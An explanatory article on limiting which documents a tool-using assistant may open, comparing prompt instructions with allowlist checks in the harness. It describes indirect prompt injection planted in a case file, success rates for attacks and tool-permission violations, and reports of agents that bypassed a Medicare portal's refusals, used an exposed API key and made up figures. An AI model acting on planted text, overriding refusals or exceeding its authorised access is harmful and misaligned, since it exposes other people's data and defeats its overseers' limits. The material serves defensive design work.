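# Limiting which documents a tool-using language model may open: allowlists in code and instructions in the prompt

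## What happens when a language model opens a document, and where can a limit be set?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot read a disk, query a database or fetch a web page by itself. Assistants that do these things pair the model with an ordinary program, called the harness, which passes text to the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Such assistants now work with email, company archives and the open web, and the people who set them up have to decide which documents an assistant may open and how to enforce that limit.

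A developer can write the limit as an instruction in the prompt or as a check that the harness runs on every request. The two may look the same from outside in ordinary use, but they behave differently when a document contains text planted to make the model open something else.

### The tool-use loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and some arguments. The harness then determines whether the call is carried out.

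Take a small law office whose assistant has three tools. The tool search_documents looks through the office's archive, open_document(id) returns the text of one document, and send_email sends a message. The "id" is an identifier, the string that names what the harness is to open. A lawyer is working on a matter whose files are D-101, D-102 and D-107. The same archive also holds D-300, which belongs to another client. The lawyer asks for a summary of the correspondence, and the loop runs like this:

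1. The harness sends the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of the three tools, and the lawyer's message.
2. The model returns a tool call: open_document, with the argument D-102.
3. The harness reads the call and fetches D-102 from the archive, using its own access rights.
4. The harness sends a new request, which contains the earlier messages, the model's tool call and the text of D-102.
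5. The model returns another tool call, and the loop repeats, or it returns the summary and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes much the same five steps for that company's models. It adds that one response can contain several calls, and that developers should write their code on that assumption. A check that looked only at the first call would miss the rest.

Code can block a request at step 3, which security engineers call an enforcement point. Where that point is located depends on the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the call only after the result is in. In that case the developer's code can't block the request, so any block has to come from controls on Anthropic's side.

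### The same limit in two forms

The law office can put its limit in the system prompt: "Open only files of this matter." This is a prompt instruction, and it takes effect only if the model follows it. Or the office can have the harness consult a set before it touches the archive:

```
allowed = {"D-101", "D-102", "D-107"}

if id not in allowed:
    return "Refused: not a file of this matter."
return archive.read(id)
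```

The set of documents a model may open is an allowlist. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an allowlist as a documented list of the specific elements that a policy allows. A denylist, which NIST calls a blocklist, names what the harness must refuse, and the harness allows everything else.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for allowlists in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *CSE 127* for a university security course. They wrote that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, a principle they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Their reason was that an omission from an allowlist is easier to notice than an omission from a denylist. If the office forgets to put D-107 on the allowlist, the assistant refuses to open it and the lawyer complains within the hour.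 If the office keeps a denylist and forgets D-300, the assistant opens it and perhaps nobody notices. The assistant would also open D-301, which a colleague scans in tomorrow for a third client, unless someone added it to the denylist. The argument covers only omissions, since adding D-300 to the allowlist by mistake is as hard to notice as leaving it off a denylist.

Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for complete mediation, their term for a check on every access to every object. In the law office, that check has to cover search_documents too. If a search returns excerpts, it can bring a paragraph of D-300 into the conversation even though open_document would block a request to open it.

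A limit written in a tool's description is only a prompt instruction unless code also enforces it, though it can look like configuration because it sits among the tool definitions. For example, a developer might write "opens files of the current matter only" in the description of open_document. OpenAI explains that its system injects tool definitions into the system message, so the model receives this restriction as text.

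The same guide goes further than a check by advising developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already has. OpenAI's example is a refund tool with no order number parameter, because the program supplies the number. The law office could treat the matter number the same way. The lawyer's login session would determine it, search_documents would take only a query, and the model would have no field in which to name another client's matter.

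### Why the model reads everything as one sequence

The system prompt reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the rest of the conversation, not through a separate, privileged channel. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that even a chat with separate messages is "still just a sequence of tokens" by the time the model gets it. Special control tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. Tool results are also part of this sequence. In a code example for OpenAI's harmony format, a weather report from a tool is in the same list of tokens as the model's own messages. In Anthropic's version of the loop, the text of D-102 is in a message that has the user's role.

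The control tokens carry information, and developers intend them to settle authority. System prompts should outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, not commands. But the wording of a passage also affects how the model treats it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. They used identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tried the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. In this test, the style of a passage outweighed its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the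 whole conversation marked as user text.

This seems to have a large effect on behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where their classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most.

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine always treat the form's contents as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be protected this way, because they don't distinguish internally between instructions and data and only predict the next token. He thinks there is a good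 chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model. His forecast is a judgement that a future architecture could prove wrong, but his advice holds for existing models.

### An instruction planted in D-102

Prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, distinguishes two kinds. A direct injection comes in the user's own message, as when a temp at the law office types that the rule about matters no longer applies. OWASP also includes messages that alter the model's behavior by accident. An indirect injection arrives in outside material such as a file or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's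 screening model to approve it. He dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022, and by February 2023 a research paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), had named the indirect kind in its full title.

The indirect route matters more for document access because the user can be honest and never see the attack. Suppose D-102 is a letter from the opposing party, and someone there has hidden instructions in it for the assistant to open D-300 as well and include its contents in the summary. The attacker can name D-300 without having seen it because file numbers are easy to guess.

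With only the prompt instruction in place, the loop runs as before up to step 4. The hidden paragraph is now in the same sequence of tokens as the office's rule, and whether D-300 is opened depends on what the model writes next. The model may ignore the paragraph, warn the lawyer about it, or write a tool call for D-300. If it writes the call, the harness fetches the document, because the call is well formed, the harness has access to the whole archive, and its code doesn't contain the rule. How often this happens depends on the model and on how persistent the attacker is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the other 1% to look for, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs.

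With the allowlist in place, the hidden paragraph may fool the model just as thoroughly. The model writes the same call for D-300. This time the harness compares the identifier with the set, finds no match, and returns a refusal as the tool result, so the archive never receives the request. The paragraph in D-102 could run to ten pages and argue brilliantly without changing this, since the code looks only at the identifier. (It does have to look at every request, and at the right name for each document, which takes some care.)

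An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly bases its argument on the difference between recognising a disguised instruction and checking whether a proposed action is permitted. Recognising the instruction is an open-ended problem because the attacker can keep rephrasing it, whereas the permission check looks only at the proposed action and has a definite answer. The article sets two conditions for this check. The request must arrive as a typed call with separate fields, because a sentence such as "please open the other client's file" would need another language model to interpret it. Ordinary code must also do the checking, because a second model acting as judge would be open to the same manipulation as the first.

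A stricter prompt instruction, telling the model to disregard anything in a document that asks it to do something, would also exclude legitimate directions, which documents often contain. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another one, and reads both to give a complete answer. In the law office, D-102 may refer to D-107 for the payment schedule, and a useful assistant will open it. To the model, that cross-reference and the planted request for D-300 are both text that makes another document seem worth opening. The allowlist lets the model open D-107 but not D-300, without the code having to identify which request was an attack.

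### Three goals that are easy to confuse

An office that asks for a limit on documents may want to stop the assistant from opening a document, revealing its contents, or acting on instructions inside it. An allowlist directly stops the assistant from opening documents that aren't on the list. It helps with the other two aims only by keeping those documents out.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a gate that either allows or denies the agent a resource. If access to D-300 is denied on every path, the model never reads its text, so the assistant has nothing from D-300 to leak. This is much stronger than telling the model to keep other clients' affairs confidential, because an assistant under that instruction may still open D-300, and an attacker could then use any later injection to try to extract the text.

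It is harder to keep the assistant from revealing a document's contents when it needs to read the document. Suppose D-101 records the lowest sum the client would accept in a settlement. The assistant has to read it to help the lawyer prepare, but must not put the figure into an email to the other side. D-101 therefore belongs on the allowlist, and the allowlist can't prevent the disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished access from confinement in their 1975 glossary. They defined "access" as the ability to make use of stored information, and "confinement" as letting a program have data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

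The classical technique for confinement is information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels through a program. Christodorescu and colleagues regard it as a promising extra layer with an unsolved problem, which is that nobody can yet tell which of a model's inputs shaped a given output. The safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of all the inputs, so once the assistant opens D-101, everything it writes afterwards counts as confidential, even a note confirming the time of a meeting.

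The limit on following instructions found in documents applies to documents that the assistant is supposed to read, like D-102. Without mentioning D-300, the hidden paragraph could ask the assistant to open D-101 and email the settlement figure to an outside address, and the allowlist would approve both documents. Developers have trained models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, but Christodorescu and colleagues class this training as a best-effort heuristic without guarantees. They also doubt that perfectly separating instructions from data would be enough, because a model cannot use a document without being influenced by it. If D-102 misstates a filing deadline, the assistant can put the wrong date in the lawyer's summary without following any instruction in the letter.

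## How reliably does a model obey an instruction not to open something?

The model will follow the law office's prompt instruction, "Open only files of this matter," in most conversations, because most lawyers ask only for their own files and most letters contain no hidden paragraphs. The instruction's reliability matters when a temp asks for D-300, a hidden paragraph contains an instruction to open it, or the model works out that D-300 would help with the task. Developers have trained models to put rules like the office's first in such cases, and researchers have measured how well the training works.

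### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's text by priority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines it as an order of privilege levels:

```
system > user > history > tool
```

The system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank the conversation history, which outranks tool results. In the law office, the rule about matters is in the system prompt, and the text of D-102 is in a tool result. If the model respects this order, it follows the rule even when a paragraph planted in D-102 contradicts it or a temp types that the rule no longer applies.

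The conflicting instructions all reach the model as text, so developers have to train it to rank them. Wallace and colleagues generated conversations in which a lower-ranking text contradicted a higher-ranking one, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Where the two were compatible, they trained the model to follow both, so that a lawyer who asks for the summary in French gets it in French. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, lists several other methods that researchers have tried since. Some add a signal to each token to mark which segment of the prompt it belongs to. Others train the model to ignore instructions embedded in data, or reward it for resolving conflicts correctly.

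A model has to recognise an instruction before it can rank it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool result that contains an email. If the user asks for a summary of the emails, this email is just data to report, but in another context the same email implies an instruction to share the details, which conflicts with the system prompt. A model that has learned the ranking perfectly can therefore still go wrong by misreading the email's role.

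The harness also affects how a message ranks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces into tool, user and "system-effective" levels. A structured tool result stays at the tool level even when Anthropic's format carries it inside a user message. But the user level also includes any task that the harness presents to a model as a user request. If the office's harness copied the text of D-102 into such a task for a second model, the planted paragraph would rank at the user level, the same as the lawyer's instructions.

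Four levels may be too few for an office that trusts its own memos more than its opponents' letters, since both arrive as tool results. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes putting numbered tags around individual passages. When passages conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers are equal. A developer can then use as many ranks as the task needs, but the model still reads the tags as part of its prompt, and the ranks have no effect unless it follows them.

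### What the tests of this training measure

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 that found system prompts to be a brittle defense in proprietary models, although a strong enough system prompt should in theory defeat both kinds of prompt injection. According to the paper, a model can give too much internal weight to a lower-priority request and follow it instead of the system prompt.

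A common kind of benchmark tests whether a model follows a given instruction. *IH-Benchmark* separates this from the question of which instruction prevails when two conflict. The law office needs to know about conflicts, because a model could score very well on the first kind of test, for example by writing exactly three paragraphs whenever someone asks for three, and still open D-300 when a letter tells it to.

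Even tests of conflicting instructions can leave out the decision to open a document. IHEval, a 2025 evaluation, covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, but its tool-use tasks supply the tool call and its result in advance. In the law office, that would mean giving the model a transcript in which someone has already opened D-102, then grading what the model writes next. *IH-Benchmark* contrasts this with an environment in which the model chooses its own calls and the calls have consequences. A limit on documents concerns those choices, so a good score on a prepared transcript is only indirect evidence that the model will obey the limit.

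### An allowlist in the prompt, tested on tools

An experiment on tools is closer to the office's situation. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, put an explicit allowlist in the system prompt and counted how often models broke it. The tools followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024 that lets an agent list a server's tools and call them.

Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions modelled on real services such as Stripe for payments and GitHub for software development. Each tool had a domain tag, and each simulated agent was allowed to use tools from only one domain. An analytics agent, for example, was allowed to use analytics tools but not payment tools. In each task, the model saw a total of 71 to 182 tools from its permitted domain and one forbidden domain, unless the proxy had removed the forbidden tools.

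The 200 tasks were written by hand, 50 in each of four categories. Direct injections named the forbidden operation, while indirect instructions only implied it, for instance by reporting that some users shouldn't have access and asking the agent to fix that. In role escalation tasks, the writer claimed special authority. Multi-step deception began with a harmless request and led to a forbidden one. Some of these "attacks" are requests that an ordinary colleague might make, such as asking an agent for customer records to update a client's details and charge the client's card for a renewal.

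The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools and received no guidance. In the second, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name, prohibited all others however the task was framed, and called any breach a security violation. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of the 200 tasks in which each model selected a forbidden tool.

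| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

(The paper's abstract says that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to". The results section gives those rates for the condition without any instruction.)

The written allowlist cut Llama's violations from 132 tasks to 8 and Haiku's from 137 to 23, but Qwen barely improved. Qwen did worst on indirect instructions, choosing a forbidden tool in 58% of those tasks despite the list. Haiku was weakest against claims of authority. Without guidance, it complied with 96% of them, including a request in which a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. With the list, it complied with 22%.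 Neither Llama nor Haiku chose a forbidden tool in any multi-step task once it had the list.

Uppala suggests that training rewards models for completing tasks, so they tend to choose the most relevant tool whether or not they have permission to use it. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It would explain how the models behaved without guidance, but not why the same one-sentence prohibition worked so much better on Llama than on Qwen, a model of similar size.

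### How the proxy reached zero

The proxy is a program between the agent and the tool server. Each agent presents a signed token stating its role, and a policy file tells the proxy which tags that role may use. The proxy then makes two checks:

1. When the agent asks what tools exist, the proxy returns only those with a permitted tag. The model never sees the names or descriptions of the others.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tag again before forwarding the call. This catches a name that the model made up or found in injected text.

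The first check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds over 1,000 requests on a single machine, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Uppala puts a model's response time at between half a second and 30 seconds, so a user wouldn't notice the difference, although a busy network could add to the delay. Uppala estimates that putting an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools in the prompt would take up about 25,000 tokens in every request.

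To test whether the proxy interfered with legitimate work, Uppala ran 140 permitted requests and let the models decide whether to call a tool. Llama completed 77.9% of them exactly with the list in the prompt and 82.1% behind the proxy. Haiku went from 19.3% to 18.6%, and Qwen fell substantially, from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy denied none of the permitted calls that the models attempted, so Uppala attributes the differences to the models seeing a different set of tools. It remains unexplained why a shorter list would make Qwen worse at choosing from it.

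Unlike the 4.0%, the 0% in the table follows from the setup. A model can't select a tool from a list that doesn't contain it, so the result would have been zero with any model and any wording. Observation alone, with no violations in 200 tasks, would only have ruled out rates above roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence. Reading the proxy's code and policy file gives stronger assurance, but only if both are correct, since a payment tool tagged as analytics would pass both checks.

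### How far the violation rates carry over

The main violation rates come from a setting in which the models had to call a tool every time. A model couldn't decline an out-of-bounds request, so it could obey the instruction only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the request. A model used in a law office can reply "I can't open that file," and this option could change the rates considerably.

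Uppala's follow-up, in which the models were free to call no tool, included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99 of them, so at most one could have ended in a forbidden call. Qwen made no call in 35% and Llama in only 13%. The ranking of the models changed completely from when they had to choose a tool. Llama had the fewest violations then, but was the least willing to call no tool in the follow-up. Its calls may have gone to permitted tools that were useless for the request, so its violation rate can't be worked out from the 13%.

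Haiku's 99% is the strongest result in the study for relying on an instruction, but Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the permitted requests, and it did just as poorly on them with no allowlist. It may have followed the list, or it may have tended not to call tools at all in this set-up. That tendency would also keep it from opening most forbidden documents, but the lawyer would stop using a model that opened so few of the permitted ones.

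The study's other limits could make its violation rates too high or too low. Uppala used one prompt template and acknowledges that worked examples or more elaborate prompting might have produced fewer violations. Two of the models have only seven and eight billion parameters, and Haiku belongs to Anthropic's line of small models, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Every attack was a user's request, so the study tested whether models obey the system prompt over the user. The paragraph hidden in D-102 would instead arrive in a tool result, which a model with good hierarchy training should resist more easily. But Uppala's tasks were plain sentences, and a determined attacker would try harder.

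For the office, the most important step is extending the checks from tools to documents, because its assistant needs open_document for every matter. A proxy that hides whole tools would leave open_document visible and approve a call for D-300. The office would have to apply the two checks to identifiers, by removing other clients' files from search results and then checking each request to open a file. The second check is indispensable because a model that has seen D-101 and D-102 can easily produce D-300, whereas the name of a hidden tool is hard to guess.

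### What a small failure rate becomes after many attempts

A failure rate of 4% sounds tolerable for an assistant that handles a few odd requests a year. It looks different if someone keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

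p = 0.04, n = 50:   1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87
```

At Llama's 4.0% failure rate, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed 87% of the time, and 17 attempts would give an even chance. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1.8% to 7.7%, so the chance for fifty attempts could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. To keep that chance below 1%, the office would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000. Confirming that rate would take around 15,000 trials without a failure, which few offices will run.

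The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but Uppala's data don't satisfy that assumption. The main experiment ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so the same request should produce the same result each time. Llama's 4.0% means that the attack worked on 8 of the 200 tasks. Repeating one of those eight would succeed at the first attempt, while repeating any of the other 192 would keep failing. The 87% applies to an attacker who sends fifty different requests, each as likely to succeed as one drawn at random from a large supply of similar tasks.

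Less extreme variation has the same effect. Suppose half of all wordings never work and the other half work 8% of the time. The average is still 4%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it fifty times has about a 49% chance of succeeding. Applying the formula to an average rate overstates the danger from this sort of repetition, because many of the attempts use wordings that never work.

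However, attackers can study a refusal and change the wording instead of repeating the same attempt, so later attempts have better odds than earlier ones. The experiments on role confusion by Ye and colleagues suggest that rewording can help an attacker a great deal. An opposing party may get only one letter into the office's archive, but if it can guess which model the office uses, it can test different wordings a thousand times on its own copy or account and send the version that worked. The office would see only that one attempt, with no earlier failures to raise suspicion.

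A published attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the type of attack and the number of attempts allowed. A model is much more resistant if attackers succeed 4% of the time with a hundred adaptive attempts than if they succeed 4% of the time with a single fixed message.

### Overreach without an attacker

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the agent had acted in an "accidental way".

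The most detailed first-hand description is in an email from OpenAI's security team to the agency in charge of the portal, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The model had found it could run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting interface without logging in. It then read parts of the portal's internal code and configuration, listed files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese report on Kwon's appearance, says that the model did consult credentials.

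The agent had a mundane task, which Dinheiro Vivo describes as research into public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Neither report mentions an instruction to keep to public pages. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", but unauthorised access is not the same as disobeying a written rule. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often a model breaks an instruction in its prompt, though it is better evidence of what a capable agent may do when it has a goal and perhaps nobody has told it where to stop.

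The agent did meet refusals, though. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it chose to "scale the fence" after the portal denied it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the blocks were a clear refusal.

The instruction hierarchy helps little here. A website's refusal reaches the model as a tool result, the lowest rank, while the request for the spending figures ranks higher. Unless the system prompt or the model's other training makes such a refusal binding, the model can treat it as one more obstacle to the task. The same would be true of the message "Refused: not a file of this matter" in the law office, but the harness there would still withhold D-300 if the model ignored the message and tried again. The Medicare portal's blocks were also code, but they could be bypassed.

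In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One report described a similar case from internal testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. A model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key (a password for programs) and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.

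It is hard to say how common this is. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach only after a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. We can't calculate a failure rate from these numbers, because the second counts organisations rather than incidents and the review may have missed some incidents. They are consistent with a very low rate, though, since even one bypassed restriction per million runs would produce thousands of cases across billions of runs.

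### Do newer models obey better?

There is a reasonable case that the best models obey such instructions reliably, or soon will. Developers now train models specifically for this kind of obedience, and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B may have had less of that training. In Uppala's follow-up, Haiku, the newest of the three models, was by far the most likely to make no call when it had no suitable tool. Uppala claims that compliance has no reliable relationship to general capability, but the claim rests on those three models, which are too few to rule out a trend. The study doesn't test the best models of late 2026, which might break a clear allowlist far less than 4% of the time.

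A newer and more capable model can be worse at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both staying within scope and reliably telling users what it had done.

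The reported behavior of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the Medicare case. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model could continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. This makes Uppala's guess about the pull of task completion more plausible, though the two cases involve different models and tests.

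None of these reports gives failure rates or the wording of the limits in OpenAI's tests. GPT-6.1 Astra may have ignored explicit prohibitions, or it may have filled gaps in vague instructions more boldly than a user would want. The second fault would matter less to an office that writes a precise rule. The decision also partly supports the optimists, because OpenAI tested for the problem and held the model back. This gives some protection to customers who use only released models, as long as the tests resemble their own work.

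A newer model won't necessarily follow the law office's prompt instruction more reliably. The same instruction might work well with this year's model and worse with its replacement. The office would have to repeat its tests after every upgrade, with attacks as well as ordinary requests, and a few hundred trials would still leave failure rates of around 1% undetected.

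## How does code check a request against a list, and where should the check stand?

A check in code doesn't need new tests with every new model, because the model has no part in the decision. But the three-line check that the law office started with didn't establish whose list applied, treated "D-107" and "d-107" as different documents, and kept no record of what it refused.

### The check, step by step

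Here is a fuller version in pseudocode. The harness runs it once for every tool call that requests a document, even when one response contains several.

```
function handle(call, session):
    decision = "refuse"
    key = none

    if call.tool == "open_document" and call.arguments is {id: text}:
        key = canonical(call.arguments.id)
        if key in allowed(session.user, session.matter):
            decision = "open"

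    log(session.user, session.matter, call, key, decision)

    if decision == "open":
        return archive.read(key)
    return "Refused: not a file of this matter."
```

Suppose the lawyer has logged in and selected her matter, so the list contains D-101, D-102 and D-107. The model reads D-102, finds a reference to the payment schedule, and requests "d-107", in lower case.

1. The code parses the call. The tool's name matches and the arguments consist of one text field, so the code goes on. A call with an extra field would end in a refusal.
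2. It takes the user and the matter from the login session.
3. It reduces "d-107" to its canonical form, the single form that stands for all the names of one document. Here that is the archive's own key, D-107.
4. It finds D-107 on the list and changes the decision to "open".
5. It logs the request and the decision.
6. It reads the document stored under the key D-107 and returns the text.

A call for D-300 goes through the same first three steps. The code then finds no match, so the decision stays at "refuse", where it started. The harness logs the call and returns the refusal.

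Only one line in the function can change the decision to "open", so the function refuses the request if the programmer forgot a case or the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder applied their principle of refusing by default to the code inside a protection mechanism as well as to the rules its users see.

Forgetting to convert names to canonical form has different effects with a denylist and an allowlist. If the office kept a denylist with D-300 on it and made this mistake, a request for "d-300" would get through. With an allowlist, the same mistake usually causes a needless refusal of "d-107", and the lawyer complains. The danger with an allowlist is that the check may resolve a name to D-107 while the archive resolves it to something else. The last step therefore reads from the archive by key. If it passed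 on the model's original string, the archive would resolve the name again, perhaps differently.

Someone could also replace the document between the check and the reading. Where such a replacement is possible, the code should open the object first, check the identity of what it has opened, and read from that same open object.

The function looks up the list again at every call, which takes a little time. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. If the firm takes the lawyer off the matter at noon, an assistant that has been working through the files since nine should lose access at noon too.

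The refusal has the same wording whether D-300 belongs to another client or doesn't exist. If the messages differed, anyone who could steer the model could find out which file numbers are in use. The log should be specific, though, because a refused call for D-300 just after the assistant opened D-102 gives the office a good reason to look closely at D-102.

### Whose permissions count

If open_document had a "user" argument, the model would fill it in, and an attacker could plant a paragraph telling the model to enter the senior partner's name. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, that gets the user and session from outside the model's arguments.

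The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant with this flaw to demonstrate the consequences. The assistant had a tool that returned a patient's history when given a patient number. The tool's code had access to every record and returned whichever one the number matched. Quarkslab logged in as patient 1 and tried to get the records of other patients under different conditions:

| Rule in the prompt | Check in the tool | Request | Result |
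|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | The user asks directly | The assistant reveals the record |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | None | The user asks directly | The attempt fails |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | None | Text planted in a file asks | The assistant reveals the record |
| None | Number must match the session | Text planted in a file asks | The tool refuses |

The last test used the original prompt, without the rule, so the prompt did not cause the refusal. Quarkslab calls the flaw a confused deputy, which is a privileged component that someone with fewer rights manipulates into misusing its access. The patient was entitled to one record, but the tool had access to all of them, and nothing in its code limited the patient's requests to that one record.

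This is a small demonstration with a home-made application and Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. Quarkslab gives no success rates, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a current model would follow the planted text. The case for the check depends less on the model, because comparing the two patient numbers gives the same result whatever led the model to make the request.

Quarkslab also shows a shorter fix, similar to OpenAI's refund tool. The model supplies no patient number, and the tool always returns the logged-in user's record, so the programmer has no comparison to get wrong. This works for a patient with one record, but the lawyer's matter has several files, and the model needs to choose among them.

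Removing an argument from a tool helps only if the model cannot alter the session. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested tools that had no argument for the tenant (the customer whose data the tool serves) and found that twelve agents had changed their own session scope, which the harness kept in a file they could write to.

### Guessable names and random handles

The office's file numbers are easy to guess. The harness could instead issue a random string, called a handle, for each document that a search returns, and keep a table matching handles to documents. The handles expire when the session ends. A planted request for D-300 then fails because "D-300" isn't in the table, and the attacker can't know in advance which handles will be.

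Saltzer and Schroeder called an unforgeable ticket of this sort a capability, and whoever presents it needs no further proof of permission. If the harness treats handles this way, their length matters a great deal. *SecureClaw* (2026), which gives agents opaque handles in place of protected data, makes the chance of guessing one depend on how many handles are live. For random guesses, the calculation looks like this:

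```
N = possible handles, L = live handles, q = guesses

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − L/N)^q

four letters:     N = 26^4 = 456,976    L = 200   q = 1,000            P ≈ 0.35
128 random bits:  N ≈ 3.4 × 10^38       L = 200   q = 1,000,000,000    P ≈ 6 × 10^−28
```

Four letters are far too few if an agent can make a thousand attempts, while 128 random bits put guessing out of the question.

The office can also give each session its own table, in which the harness enters only documents that the lawyer may open. A lucky guess then gets an attacker nothing beyond those documents, so the handles can be as short as "3". In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes a similar arrangement in an agent from the company he founded. The harness gives each button or field on a web page a short number and keeps the mapping to the real element. It also adds a version number, as in 1:10, so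 that a reference to an outdated page fails instead of pressing whatever button is now number 10. Vardanyan considered long identifiers that are unique across all versions, but they use more tokens.

Handles don't remove the need for an allowlist, because code still has to decide which documents get a handle. They are also awkward in a law office, because the lawyer will type "open D-107" and D-102 refers to the payment schedule by its file number. The harness has to translate these file numbers into documents, and it needs the same check as before when it does.

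### What the check guarantees

The guarantee depends on three premises:

- **Routes.** Every route from the assistant to a document passes the check, including searches that return excerpts.
- **Names.** The check resolves each name to the object that the archive will actually open.
- **Control.** The model can't change the list, the session or the checking code.

If all of these conditions hold, no text can make the assistant open an object outside the list. Suppose the assistant has opened D-300. Every route passes through the check, so the check must have approved the request. The check resolves names correctly and approves a request only if the resolved name is on the list, so D-300 must have been on the list. The model can't add to the list, so whoever maintains it must have added D-300.

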